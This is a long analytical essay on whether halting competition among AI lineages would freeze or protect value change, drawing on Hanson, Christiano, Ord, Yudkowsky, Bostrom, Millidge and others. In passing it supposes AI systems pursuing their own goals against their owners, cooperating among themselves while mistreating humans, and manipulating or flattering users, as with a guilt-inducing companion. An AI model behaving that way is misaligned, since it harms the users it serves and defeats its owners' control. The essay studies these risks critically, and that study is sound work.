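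Readers of a repost argued about the second of these doubts. Falk Lieder thought the taste for sucralose was predictable, because an evolved sugar detector responds to only a few features and a good imitation will trigger it. Erich Grunewald replied that poetry, chess and monasticism would have been practically impossible to predict this way. Designers may be able to use Lieder's account to predict that training will misfire, but it seems less useful for predicting how.

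Hanson's comparison works if people fear change itself, but most people seem to fear only change they don't endorse. A grandmother might accept that her grandchildren left her church after years of reading and argument, but not that they left because of a mistake in a company's training software. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a mechanical mind could feel joy if people carefully crafted it to have that ability. They appear to object to minds whose values came from a process that nobody understood or controlled, and that objection allows changes that the earlier generation would endorse.

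Hanson could answer that human values have mostly changed without anyone's endorsement, and he would have a point. Early farmers, for example, did not choose the hierarchies that followed. To be consistent, a person should then count unendorsed change as a loss in human descendants as well as in AI, though perhaps a smaller loss where the descendants still share most human feelings. Counting such change as a loss is a much weaker position than forbidding change.

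Bostrom suggested one way to apply such a test, which he called a safety pact. Before modifying yourself, you give some agents you trust the power to undo the modification if they believe you would not have approved of it beforehand. An upload could appoint an unmodified copy of itself as overseer, with a limited time to reverse the change. The pact fixes a right of reversal but no particular values. It suits new mental abilities better than new opinions. An overseer who has not heard a good argument may reverse the change of mind it produced, and one who has heard it may no longer judge as they would have before.

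Carlsmith found parts of Hanson's wider critique of the AI risk debate implausible, but thought it pointed to a real discomfort about how much control some people want over the values that steer the future. The discomfort is most justified when someone trusts *no* process of change, not even careful reflection by beings much like us. The parity argument does lead that person to fix a full set of values, but everyone else can accept some changes and refuse others.

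### Who holds the strong claim

None of these writers maintains that ending competition requires fixing a full set of values. Hanson presents something close to that claim, but as an absurd consequence of other people's fears. He also opposes halts. *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (Hanson 2021) attacks the proposal that humanity should spend centuries or longer working out what is valuable before it starts irreversible projects such as settling space. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in is feasible and warn that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe. MacAskill thinks lasting lock-in is fairly likely to begin within our lifetimes, but he wants to steer it, and several of the mechanisms he describes worry him.

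Bostrom comes closest to a moderate version of this view. His singleton must protect its constitution indefinitely, but it could be fairly minimal and barely disrupt its inhabitants' lives. Assadi presents a civilisation whose AIs have unchanging goals as one way for humanity to choose its future, and does not rule out others.

*Liberalism Forever* (2026), which defends liberal institutions as a way to govern the far future, criticises people who write on the long-term future for neglecting economics and political science, but finds that they rarely advocate explicitly illiberal policies. Freezing everyone's values would presumably be such a policy, so this is some indirect evidence that they rarely advocate it.

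## The case that reflection can continue once competition is suspended

Halting selection might protect value change instead of preventing it. Paul Christiano's *Decoupling deliberation from competition* gives the main reason, which is that competition can stop people from working out what they value. Christiano uses "deliberation" to mean thinking about what we want, learning about the world and from one another, settling disagreements, and finding better ways to do all this. Reflection is a large part of it. He uses "competition" to mean activities such as making money, racing to build infrastructure, running political campaigns and fighting wars.

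### How competition interferes

Competition pushes people to take on whatever traits win fights, to hand decisions to whichever AI is available first, and to adopt the ideologies that spread best. Suppose Alice owns a company and wants to spend ten years deciding what to do with her fortune. If her rival Bob reinvests all his profits during those years, she may have little influence left by the time she decides. She will be tempted to spend less time thinking, or to let an AI system she does not yet trust do the thinking for her.

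Alice and Bob could agree to pause until both have made up their minds. Christiano thinks this is a lot to ask, because they would have to pause both fighting and any economic development that might later give one of them an advantage. His alternative is to let competition continue but keep it from affecting their deliberation. Alice and Bob each delegate to AI systems that earn money, fight if necessary and keep their owner safe. Soon Alice and Bob's own efforts matter so little to the competition that they can spend their time thinking. When Alice has decided what she wants, she tells her AI systems how to use the influence they have gathered.

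This works only if each AI tries to do what its owner wants, which Christiano calls intent alignment. If the most competitive AI systems want to win for their own sake, Alice has to empower one of them to keep up with Bob, and it eventually competes with her too. The strategy-stealing assumption must also hold fairly well, because Alice's AI has to keep pace with rivals that do not care what anyone concludes on reflection.

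Decoupling in this form is weaker than a halt on selection, since Alice's AI could still outgrow Bob's. Alice would reach her own conclusions, but the resources she had for acting on them would depend on how well her AI competed. In a discussion with Wei Dai, Christiano described his typical case as a world with secure property rights and a high quality of life for everyone, which is much closer to a halt.

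Persuasion is a problem in either version. Alice needs to hear Bob's arguments to reason well, but Bob can choose what to tell her and play on her fears, and each has a reason to become smarter quickly to manipulate the other. Christiano suggests that they could deliberate apart for a while or agree early on to avoid certain kinds of manipulation, but he does not think either is a clean solution. Bargaining is also difficult, because the winner has less reason to promise to treat the loser with respect once the result is clear. Both would gladly promise this while neither knows who will end up stronger, so they might agree not to learn the result until they have reached a fuller settlement.

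### The long reflection

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) contains the best-known plan for a pause. Humanity would first reach existential security, where the risk of extinction or another permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. People would then spend a long time working out what they want from the future before trying to achieve it. Ord calls this period the Long Reflection.

Security has to come first because a long pause gives disasters more time to happen. During a pause, as under a permanent rule against competition, a low but constant risk is not enough for lasting safety. *What is existential security* quotes Ord's calculation that if the risk instead started at 1 per cent per century and fell by a tenth each century, humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely would be just over 90 per cent.

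Ord asks people to be sufficiently confident about the broad shape of their aims before each bold and potentially irreversible action. Passages that Hanson quotes give redesigning human biology as an example. Ord seems to apply the test to each action separately, so the reflection could end for one decision long before another. He wants only the minimum binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone, because he fears that a stronger world government might lock in bad values. Within those limits, people's values and ways of life could change freely.

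MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and on another occasion for a million years. He gave more detail in *What We Owe the Future*, which the critical essay *The long reflection as the great stagnation* quotes at length. He would increase cultural diversity where possible, allow fairly free migration, discourage lying and brainwashing (especially by people in power), and delay settling the stars by many centuries. He would also prevent any culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the others, which might require limiting the population of any one country.

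This would not stop every kind of selection. Societies would still gain and lose members depending on how much people liked living in them, and some ideas would still displace others. MacAskill wants cultural evolution to continue, but without counting high fertility or fast economic growth as evidence that a society is morally better. The critical essay points out that a limit on population could undermine this scheme. If the most attractive countries were already among the most powerful, they would have to close their borders, and migration would no longer show where people prefer to live. An office could count applications to immigrate instead, but applying is easier than moving, so applications would be weaker evidence of what people want.

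MacAskill has since made the idea more general. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) treats the long reflection as one possible form of "viatopia", an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He compares it to a teenager who has not chosen a career but knows that a good education will keep options open. His provisional list of what such a society needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and other negative-sum competition, people who are able and motivated to reflect on their values, and a form of debate in which better arguments win over time. Most of the list concerns what should stay open or grow, but the framework itself should stay fixed, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. MacAskill leaves the institutions for later essays, so it is hard to judge how much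 force this stability would require.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a powerful AI should predict where humanity's reflection would lead. He starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

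The AI would extrapolate the volition of all humanity by estimating what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would include how people influence one another, since nobody forms their values alone.

The AI would act only where the predicted wishes agreed, and would leave options open where they were unpredictable or contradictory. Agreement would depend on how strong and consistent the wishes were, not only on how many people held them, so a strong, consistent wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky came to doubt some of these rules within the same paper. If people need a compromise to change the rules, they also need one to remove that requirement,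 so poor early rules might last too long. He came to think that a strong enough agreement should be able to replace the whole procedure.

The programmers would fix the starting procedure and have it count the wishes of the billions of people alive at the time. Yudkowsky acknowledges that giving the decision to humanity "is still a decision" and that different starting procedures might lead to different results. The rest would be open, including whether chimpanzees should become citizens and whether to keep the AI at all. The AI would predict how people's deliberation would go, so nobody would have to wait centuries for it to end. As people became wiser and their actual choices matched the predicted ones, ordinary voting could take over.

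This would separate deliberation from competition more thoroughly than Christiano's plan, because a predicted future self does not have to earn a living. But predicted people would do most of the reflecting. A woman who learns that she would accept some policy after fifty years of thought has not done that thinking herself, and she may reasonably want to check the prediction.

Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge" who could look at the predicted outcome and stop it. He worried that an American of 1800 with this power might have refused the America of 2000, since even most abolitionists then would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Letting the present generation veto the outcome protects against a faulty AI, but it also blocks moral changes that this generation would accept only after long thought. He warned in 2004 that he might scrap the idea the following year, so it is better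 treated as a sketch of a goal than as a design for an AI.

### A worked arrangement

None of these proposals gives a full set of rules, but a simple one is possible. Suppose that 100 parties divide the energy and computing power of the solar system. Some are groups of humans with AI systems acting for them, and others are lineages of AI systems. A body they all trust enforces five rules.

Each party holds one hundredth of the resources. The total may grow, but the shares stay equal, and parties may trade goods but not shares.

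A cap on copying gives each party one successor and one vote. Without it, a party could pack the debate with copies of itself. If five out of 100 parties ran 20 copies each, they would have 100 voices against the other parties' 95.

Nobody may attack another party, and that includes altering its mind without consent.

The parties deliberate in ten-year rounds. They spend most of each round in separate groups, which makes it harder for one manipulator to reach everybody at once. At the end of each round they all meet, and each party hears the case of one other party chosen at random.

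Ordinary decisions require a majority vote, but irreversible ones require two-thirds. Irreversible decisions would include sending ships to other stars, deleting a party, or building a mind that can never change its values.

At the start, five of the 100 parties believe that nobody should build a mind that cannot refuse its work. They have a good case, perhaps evidence that such minds suffer. Each time a party that disagrees hears this case, it has a 30 per cent chance of adopting the view. When a party that holds the view hears from one that does not, it has a 10 per cent chance of giving the view up.

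In the first round, about five of the other 95 parties hear the case, and on average 1.4 of them accept it. The original five lose 0.5 of a supporter on average, so the total rises from 5 to about 6. If p is the share of parties that hold the view, the expected change in each round is approximately

0.3p(1 − p) − 0.1p(1 − p) = 0.2p(1 − p)

The change is small at first and largest when opinion is evenly split. If each round goes as expected, the view reaches about 25 per cent after 10 rounds, a majority after 16 (160 years) and two thirds after 19. Since every party has exactly one successor in each round, none of the rise is due to selection. Parties that hold the view together own far more resources than before, but no party has gained any from another.

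Now suppose that the parties compete and that the view slows its holders' growth, because minds that can refuse work sometimes do. If its holders grow about 2.2 per cent a year more slowly than the others, their resources fall by a fifth relative to the others' in each ten-year round. Even with the same success in argument, the share of resources behind the view drops from 5 per cent to about 4.8 per cent in the first round. If parties also receive attention in proportion to their wealth, that share keeps falling. Competition can therefore eliminate a view that would have won the argument, which is the best reason to think that a halt to competition protects value change.

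The 30 and 10 per cent figures are assumptions, and a manipulative argument could have the same advantage as a good one. Even if both probabilities were 10 per cent, so that neither side argued better, the view would have about a one in ten chance of reaching a majority at some point by luck. The calculation does not show whether groups that reflect for a long time reach the same conclusions or fall under the control of their best persuaders.

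### Power over the pause

Hanson called the long reflection "a spectacularly bad idea". He points out that many small choices, made by different people for related reasons, add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to undo. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take a much more intrusive government than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. People would also get used to discussing things while little changed, and many might come to see this as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. In a passage Hanson quotes from *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker asks why people who had managed to do philosophy together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

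The objection is strong against a plan to prevent every irreversible change, but weaker against Ord's test for bold actions or the five rules above, which would let customs, languages and moral opinions change irreversibly. This narrower plan offers less protection, however. A general habit of relying on AI advisers could change the future as much as a fleet of starships, and nobody would vote on it. Guaranteeing against all such drift would require something like the government Hanson describes.

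The danger of a permanent veto depends on the voting rule. If ending the pause takes 90 votes out of 100, any 11 parties can block it. The parties could instead have the rules lapse every fifty years unless a majority renews them. A small group could then no longer prolong the pause, but parties that expected to win a race would have a reason to vote against renewal, and one lapse might end the pause for good.

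*Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, records another objection, that humanity must make large, irreversible decisions about matters such as global governance and cognitive enhancement before it can reach safety. Those are among the decisions that the reflection was meant to inform. The worked arrangement has the same difficulty, because somebody must decide which beings count as parties and how large a share each one gets before the deliberation about justice begins. The parties could revise these choices later, but those who gained from the original division would also vote on the revisions.

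A contributor to *Robin Hanson on the long reflection* thinks the dispute is about values, because Hanson does not aim at a future that is good by present human standards. That may explain why the plan does not appeal to him, but it does not rebut his point about the veto, which should worry people who share present values as much as anyone.

### Stagnation and delay

A pause might also make people poorer and less inventive. *The long reflection as the great stagnation* concedes that MacAskill may not intend to prohibit economic growth, but predicts that a ban on settling space would eventually limit it. It argues that once growth ends, people can become richer only at others' expense, so they put more effort into political manoeuvring and use moral arguments to claim resources. The essay recommends reflecting while growth and settlement continue.

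The five rules allow growth, but equal shares weaken the incentive to produce it, because a party whose invention increases total output receives only a hundredth of the gain. The others could reward inventors with comforts and honours that cannot buy copies, votes or a permanent share of resources. Assadi observes that a future people have chosen can still include competition, as long as someone sets it up for a purpose. Christiano similarly suggests letting states compete to be good places to live. These measures would help with stagnation, but people might still reason less carefully if their mistakes had no consequences for them.

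Delay seems to lose little value if everybody waits. Christiano estimated that each year of delay in settling space would lose about a billionth of the future's value. At that rate, 10,000 years of reflection would lose 0.001 per cent, and a million years would lose 0.1 per cent. He also guessed that failures of deliberation which the wisest people alive today could avoid would lose about 10 per cent. Reflecting for 10,000 years would therefore be worthwhile if it prevented more than one ten-thousandth of that loss. These are rough personal guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to reverse the conclusion.

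The calculation includes only the long-run total. People alive today may care much more about getting a cure in 20 years instead of 200, so a pause on settling space is easier to defend than one on medicine. The loss is also very different for a party that waits alone, since its rivals could claim the nearby stars first. Christiano imagined biological humans deliberating for ten years to a generation, but admitted that even this might be unrealistic. His best guess was that quick, early agreements would keep people who wanted to think slowly from losing too much.

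### Openness as a fixed value

Critics can still object that these plans do fix one value, open-mindedness. MacAskill comes close to admitting this. In a passage quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), he says that if lock-in is going to happen either way, we should push towards open-minded and exploratory values rather than narrow-minded and unreflective ones. Prospect approvingly describes his aim as a focus on "meta-values", such as reason, reflection and empathy, rather than a particular political, sexual or religious morality.

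The objection is partly right. Suppose one of the 100 parties is a religious community that believes its scripture has settled every moral question and that doubt is a sin. It could go on teaching this under the five rules, but it would have to attend the meetings, and arguments it considers wicked might slowly weaken its members' loyalty. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* criticises MacAskill for paying too little attention to conscience, and this community would probably agree, since its members don't regard their faith as a hypothesis for humanity to explore.

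A party could accept the rules without valuing reflection. It might expect everyone else to see the truth in the end, or it might prefer a truce to a war it could lose. The rules require it to tolerate reflection by others, which it can do while thinking reflection a waste of time. The parties could also vote to end reflection. Similarly, Yudkowsky's AI would replace itself or shut down if it predicted that people would not want their extrapolated wishes carried out. In both cases, reflection would stop if people who had reflected decided against it.

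Like the sect that regards copying as holy, a party that values growth for its own sake gains little from that exit. It can argue for growth at every meeting, but it gets none of the extra share it wants while the rules are in force.

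## The case that values need selection to stay in working order

In the arrangement with 100 equal parties, a party whose members grew careless and stopped repairing their machines would still be entitled to a hundredth of the resources, and no neighbour could outgrow it. Robin Hanson's work on culture implies that this protection is dangerous. He thinks competition between cultures keeps their norms workable, and that norms tend to decay without it. If he is right, ending selection would tend to make values worse, rather than freezing them or letting them become wiser.

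### Cultural drift

Hanson's *Our Big Oops* compares a culture to a car. A driver stays on the road only if the speed, the bends and the delays in steering all stay within limits. Likewise, a culture stays adaptive (roughly, the groups that hold it survive and reproduce) only if cultures vary enough and face enough selection pressure. The amounts needed depend on how fast the environment changes and how fast cultures change for internal reasons. Variety is necessary because the selection term of the Price equation is zero for any norm that every culture shares, however harsh life is.

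A simple model shows why the balance between selection and environmental change matters. Suppose there is a gap between a culture's norms and the norms that would best suit its circumstances. In each generation, selection closes a fraction s of this gap and changes in the environment widen it by v. The gap then settles at v/s. If v is 1 and s is 0.5, the gap settles at 2. If the environment changes five times as fast and s falls to 0.05, it settles at 100. Without selection, the gap keeps growing. Even in an unchanging environment, norms that take a random step of about one unit per generation are typically about 10 units from their starting point after 100 generations.

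Hanson thinks that most cultures were safe three hundred years ago. The world's population doubled only about once in a thousand years, so circumstances changed slowly. Hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures were all reluctant to change, and war, famine and disease often tested them. When one of them went wrong, its neighbours soon replaced it.

All four conditions have since worsened. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years. States merged the peasant cultures into a few hundred national ones, and the elites of those nations now largely share a single culture. Because of peace and wealth, cultures hardly ever die. People also admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival. Differences in fertility are the main selection pressure left, and they take centuries to have much effect.

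Hanson's thesis concerns shared norms, which one person or company cannot easily change alone. A young couple, for example, cannot change the age at which everyone around them expects people to marry. He exempts anything that one person or company can easily vary, such as technology and business practice. These still improve quickly because a factory can try a new machine and go bankrupt if it fails.

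Hanson describes two ways in which such norms become maladaptive. They may drift at random, as in the model, or revert to older tendencies that selection had suppressed. Farming societies taught people to work, obey and fight more than foragers had, and to have more children. Now that selection pressure has eased, he thinks people are returning to forager habits, with more leisure, travel, democracy and promiscuity, and less religion, war and self-control.

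The best evidence for the thesis is low fertility, because a population that does not replace itself will eventually disappear. Hanson's other examples, including heavy spending on medicine and education, are weaker. Rich people may spend more on medicine because they want to live longer and can afford to try. His projection is also a simple extrapolation, in which the world's population and economy shrink while insular religious groups such as the Amish double every twenty years. At that rate a group of one million would reach eight billion in about 260 years, but few trends last that long, and a group that large might not stay insular.

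Hanson uses "drift" more broadly than it is used in "value drift", to mean any cultural change unrelated to adaptive pressure, even one that people argued for carefully and are glad of. If campaigners persuade a country to abandon a cruel but profitable practice, that may be cultural drift, although many would call it moral progress. The earlier example, the view that nobody should build minds unable to refuse work, would also qualify, because it spread by argument while making its holders less competitive. Hanson is therefore criticizing reflection as well as idleness.

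### Markets for AI cultures

In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson argues that capitalism made work more regimented and kept it adaptive, since badly run firms lose money. People feared the same would happen to love, parenting and government, and used their new wealth to prevent it. He believes that these areas have drifted as a result, and that large capitalist organisations will probably eventually constrain them too.

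AI could bring this about sooner. Cheap copying would push AI workers' earnings down to subsistence, as Bostrom expected for uploads, leaving little room for unprofitable habits. *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* tentatively proposes that if human-level AI arrives before the present civilisation declines, capitalism might select among AI cultures strongly enough to end cultural drift. Most people oppose letting markets run more of human life but seem to mind less when markets run the lives of AIs.

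Hanson sees two attitudes that could prevent this. People might love AIs too much and give them rights like those that shelter human workers from the market. Or they might fear AIs too much and pass laws tying them to human values, which would stop AI cultures from evolving on their own. A halt on selection among AI lineages would rule out his remedy whichever attitude motivated it. He is not sure the remedy would work, and warns in *Our Big Oops* that possibly none of the ways he lists of restoring selection, including AI, would restore enough of it.

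### Millidge on competition and kindness

Hanson is concerned mainly with whether cultures survive. The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes a case that should appeal more to people who care about kindness. In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge responds to the fear that competition among trillions of AIs would remove every value except the desire for power and growth. This fear is best known from the blogger Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch".

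Millidge points out that plankton live under fierce competition in fairly uniform water, yet have not converged on a single best species. When one species becomes common, others can gain by specialising in exploiting it, which reduces its advantage. Energy used for one ability is also unavailable for another. This is good evidence that competition can preserve variety, but not that the variety will include anything people would value, as Millidge accepts in the case of plankton.

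Millidge argues from human history that competition between groups favours traits that hold a group together, because people who cooperate can defeat people who fight one another. Affection makes people help their friends, and anger makes them punish cheats. Cultures later turned these drives into ideals they could teach to children, such as justice and duty. Millidge concludes that competition produced many of the values people hope to give AIs, but he thinks slack, meaning spare resources that let a creature survive without doing what works best, mostly produces aimless change.

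His reason is that most ways of moving away from an optimum are bad. This is true of fitness by definition, since any small change from a peak lowers it. But a couple who have two children instead of eight, and use the extra time for friends and music, have moved away from the fitness optimum, and many people would call this an improvement. The argument is stronger for random changes to something complicated. Honesty, for example, depends on memory, self-control and some concern for other people, and a random change to any of these is more likely to damage honesty than to improve it. Biologists have measured how traits fare when selection on them weakens, with mixed results. Reflection is not random, however, so the argument does not show that deliberate changes would usually make values worse.

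Competition does not always lead to cooperation. Millidge lists six conditions under which he expects it to produce values that people would recognise, and AI systems might not meet all of them.

| Condition | Why it matters | How AI systems might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any single member | One system may become far more capable than the rest |
| Gains from cooperating | Both sides do better by trading than by fighting | Systems with single, opposed goals may have little to trade |
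| Some risk of cheating | Many moral rules exist to prevent it | Systems that can read one another's internal states may make cheating impossible |
| Memory and reputation | A cheat pays for it later | They will probably have better memories than people |
| Good communication | Large groups can make agreements | They may communicate far faster than people |
| Limited computing power | It is cheaper to follow a rule such as "do not steal" than to work out every case | They may be able to calculate each time whether stealing pays |

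The third and sixth conditions are odd because failing to meet them need not cause harm. If nobody could cheat, people might not need honesty as a virtue, and Millidge says this could be a good thing. AI systems might also merge instead of trading, and then theories about separate agents with fixed preferences would no longer apply. He thinks merging could lead to very large combined minds and perhaps eventually to a singleton. If so, competition would have led to its own end, and values that depended on it would no longer have it to sustain them.

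The first condition matters most for humans, as a standard example from game theory shows. Two agents meet repeatedly, and after each meeting they have a probability d of meeting again. If both cooperate, each gets 3. An agent that cheats a cooperating partner gets 5, but the partner never cooperates again and both get 1 at every later meeting. Cooperating is worth 3/(1 − d) and cheating is worth 5 + d/(1 − d), so cooperating is better if d is above one half. Suppose instead that one agent is so strong that it can take 5 every time, whatever the other does. Cheating is then worth 5/(1 − d), which is always more than 3/(1 − d), so the stronger agent has no self-interested reason to cooperate, however long the relationship lasts. AIs of similar strength might treat one another well for Millidge's reasons and still treat humans badly.

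Several readers objected along these lines in comments on Millidge's talk. One compared the AIs to companies, which have reputations and keep agreements, and said that a world of only companies would be dead. Another distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from cooperating for personal gain. People who cooperate only for gain will betray their allies once they no longer benefit, and a capable AI could work out when that is without ever feeling friendship. The same reader agreed that slack does not reliably produce goodness, but said that no natural force does, including competition.

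In what appears to be his own reply, Millidge mostly agreed. He accepted that cooperation among AIs might leave humans out, and claimed only that competition can produce goodness and did so in human evolution. This is much weaker than the claim that values need competition. The human case shows that competition can create good values, but not that those values would decay if it stopped. Millidge also recommends making as many AIs as possible well aligned from the start, rather than relying on competition alone.

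### Three meanings of "adaptive"

A reader of *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* complained that Hanson uses "adaptive" in several senses. The word can describe a culture that spreads well, by persuasion or by births, or an AI that is profitable for its owner, who then runs more copies of it. It can also suggest that something is good for the people who live with it. Hanson's remedy appeals to most people only if the same things are adaptive in all three senses.

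Profit and spreading largely go together for AIs owned by companies, which answers part of the complaint, but for humans they often don't. The same reader pointed out that rich capitalist countries have low birth rates, and blamed advertising that competes with family life and employers who demand long hours. If that is right, the market has helped cause the decline that Hanson most wants to reverse.

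Profit and human welfare coincide less reliably. Suppose a company sells two AI companions. One encourages its users to see their friends and loses a tenth of its subscribers each year, because some no longer need it. The other makes its users feel guilty about leaving and loses a twentieth. If the two attract new customers equally well, the second ends up with twice as many subscribers. Competition has kept the product working well for the company even though it harms users. Customers can penalize companies whose products harm them, but only if they notice the harm and are able to leave. If AI systems mostly traded with one another, human customers would have even less influence over what sold.

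The same difficulty arises in deciding who loses from cultural drift. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks why it would be a problem if the Amish replaced liberal culture, since selection is supposed to replace unsuccessful cultures. Hanson answered that people value things about their own culture that would be lost, much as Romans who loved their culture had reason to keep a Christian one from replacing it. He added that the fall of a culture as global as today's would probably be very destructive.

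This is a reasonable answer, but it makes Hanson's proposal for AI harder to accept. Someone who wants to save liberal culture gains little if it is replaced by AI cultures that evolved to make money rather than by the Amish. According to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Hanson expects that a poorer, more competitive future would probably discard truth-seeking, which he himself holds sacred. The essay calls this doubtful, because knowing the truth is useful, and suggests protecting truth-seeking in something like monasteries. A monastery keeps a value alive by sheltering it from competition, which is nearly the opposite of Hanson's remedy.

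### Fitness without rivals

Bostrom used the plague to show that fitness is not the same as worth. A plague germ that spreads from city to city is very fit, but nobody thinks the world improves as it replaces people. Similarly, a value can win without being good.

Hanson can accept this, because he makes a different claim. *The Biggest Innovations Are Adaptive* argues that a goal has influence in the distant future only if creatures living then still hold it, so those creatures must be "adaptive enough, relative to its competition". On this view, lineages that die out achieve nothing in the long run. His 2021 version of the argument, *On Evolved Values*, considers someone who builds a useful bridge but has fewer children as a result. If the willingness to build bridges passes to children through genes or upbringing, fewer descendants will have it, so more bridges now may mean fewer later.

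That answer leaves out goals that can be completed. A woman who feeds a starving village has achieved something even if she has no children and nobody imitates her. It works better for goals that require continuing effort, such as keeping a forest alive for ten thousand years. Even then, survival is not sufficient, because an institution can survive by abandoning its purpose, as a monastery would if it became a casino to stay open.

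A halt on selection changes the argument more fundamentally, because Hanson's phrase "relative to its competition" combines two requirements, that a lineage replace itself and that it keep up with its rivals. Under competition, a lineage that only replaces itself shrinks relative to any rival that grows, as the slower trading agents did relative to the faster ones. If a halt holds both lineages to one successor per system, the lineage that only replaces itself can last indefinitely with the same values. The bridge-builder's generosity then no longer makes generous descendants rarer. Hanson's advice to avoid such sacrifices depends on having rivals who don't make them.

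Even without competitors, AI systems must replace themselves to survive as a population. If each leaves an average of only 0.99 working successors, their number halves about every 69 rounds. A rule that every system must have a successor is not enough, because somebody still has to keep the power stations running and replace worn-out chips. Values that made everyone neglect this work would end the population. Low human fertility is a similar problem, since a shrinking population can disappear even without a faster-growing group like the Amish nearby.

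Needing to survive restricts a society's values much less than needing to win. Many values are compatible with maintaining a power station, and a society could check the station directly instead of waiting for a rival to expose any neglect. But when one of Hanson's peasant cultures failed, people with different habits were ready to take over its land. This society might lack that safeguard, because if all 100 parties slowly adopted the same careless habits, nobody would be left to take over. The parties could reduce this risk by staying different from one another and copying whatever maintenance practices worked best, neither of which requires any party to take another's share. They would still have to notice that their own practices were failing.

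## Keeping selection but choosing what it rewards

Under directed selection, some lineages still grow faster than others, but somebody decides which traits to reward, as farmers do with livestock. Equal shares, by contrast, protect careless parties as well as thoughtful ones, and open competition rewards whatever wins. Applied to AI systems, directed selection might keep the pressure that Hanson thinks norms need without producing the selfishness that Hendrycks fears. But whoever runs the scheme has to choose what to reward, which a halt on selection can mostly avoid.

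### Taxes and subsidies for valued kinds of mind

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they are conscious and do things like playing, joking and making art for their own sake. If more single-minded agents would otherwise outcompete them, he proposes changing the fitness function, which determines how many successors each kind of agent leaves. Eudaemonic agents would then do best in at least some niche. He denies that this amounts to helping the weak, since laws and institutions already help determine which types are strong.

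One crude method is to ban uploads from outsourcing their mental functions to specialised modules. A ban would sacrifice the efficiency that modules bring to many tasks. Bostrom prefers taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. Uploads would then outsource only where the gains were largest, and the authority could set the tax high enough for eudaemonic minds to thrive.

The effect of a tax depends on its rate, as the earlier trading agents show. Suppose one group of agents reinvests everything, another spends a little on enjoyment, and each group holds 100 units. In a month the reinvesting group gains 10 units and the spending group gains 9. A 5 per cent tax on the reinvesting group's gains raises half a unit, and if the spending group receives it, both groups grow by 9.5 per cent and selection between them stops. At any higher rate, selection favours the agents that spend on enjoyment.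 If the reinvesting group already owns nine times as much as the other, a 1 per cent tax is enough to equalise growth, because the taxed group is much larger than the group it subsidises.

Bostrom aims to maximise the total wealth of eudaemonic agents, or at least to keep it from reaching zero. He does not want to reshape every niche, because robots without feelings could own property and still be useful to these agents. The agents' share of the world's wealth might then fall even as their total wealth rose.

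People who value eudaemonic minds could pay for them, but Bostrom doubts that this would be enough. Powerful single-minded agents might rob eudaemonic ones, either openly or by persuading governments to pass laws in their favour. Some eudaemonic agents might lose their eudaemonic tastes or have offspring without them, and their population would shrink unless at least as many other agents acquired those tastes. There is also a free-rider problem, since a million people might all want such minds to exist in the distant future while each leaves the others to pay for them.

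The tax makes its adopters less productive, so, as with any local restraint, rivals without it can outcompete them, and Bostrom thinks only a singleton could sustain it. A single country might abandon the tax long before rivals overran it, because its government could foresee the danger. Bostrom considers another route, in which a general struggle for resources breaks out and some eudaemonic agents bargain their way into the winning coalition. If minds could verifiably commit to a permanent alliance, these agents would then be permanently safe. But such an alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, and the struggle would be a wasteful and dangerous way to create one.

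In practice, the tax office would struggle to tell which systems qualify, because there is no agreed test for consciousness. A company might add a poetry module to a mindless program to claim the subsidy.

### AI systems as domesticated animals

Companies and customers already choose which AI systems to copy, so a kind of directed selection exists without a singleton. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use this fact to argue against Hendrycks. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too.

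They treat selection as a matter of degree, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In the textbook case, small random variations arise, offspring inherit only from their parents, and nobody plans the result. AI developers, by contrast, make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from rival lineages. Most importantly, people with some foresight decide which variants to keep.

The usual test of domestication is whether humans control an animal's reproduction. House cats barely meet it, because most choose their own mates. According to Boudry and Friederich, AI systems meet it easily, because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. Selfishness usually helps animals reproduce in the wild, but not in many breeds of dog, because owners kill or refuse to breed dogs that attack people.

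Hendrycks therefore seems to switch between two meanings of "natural selection". He shows that AI systems will undergo natural selection in Lewontin's broad sense, but we should expect selection to produce selfishness only when it is blind. This criticism is sound but only partly reassuring, because, as Boudry and Friederich stress, domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing while keeping full control of their reproduction.

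Markets might also reward dangerous traits that no individual buyer or seller wants. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power both became safer despite economic competition, as passengers, regulators and courts punished failures. For example, after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed lapses in Pan Am's security, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has far more uses than a reactor and its designers understand it less well. But they note that breeders worked successfully for centuries without knowing about DNA, although they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

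The comparison with airlines is weakest where customers cannot see the harm. Everyone notices a plane crash, but a person whose AI adviser flatters him into a bad decision may give the adviser a high rating.

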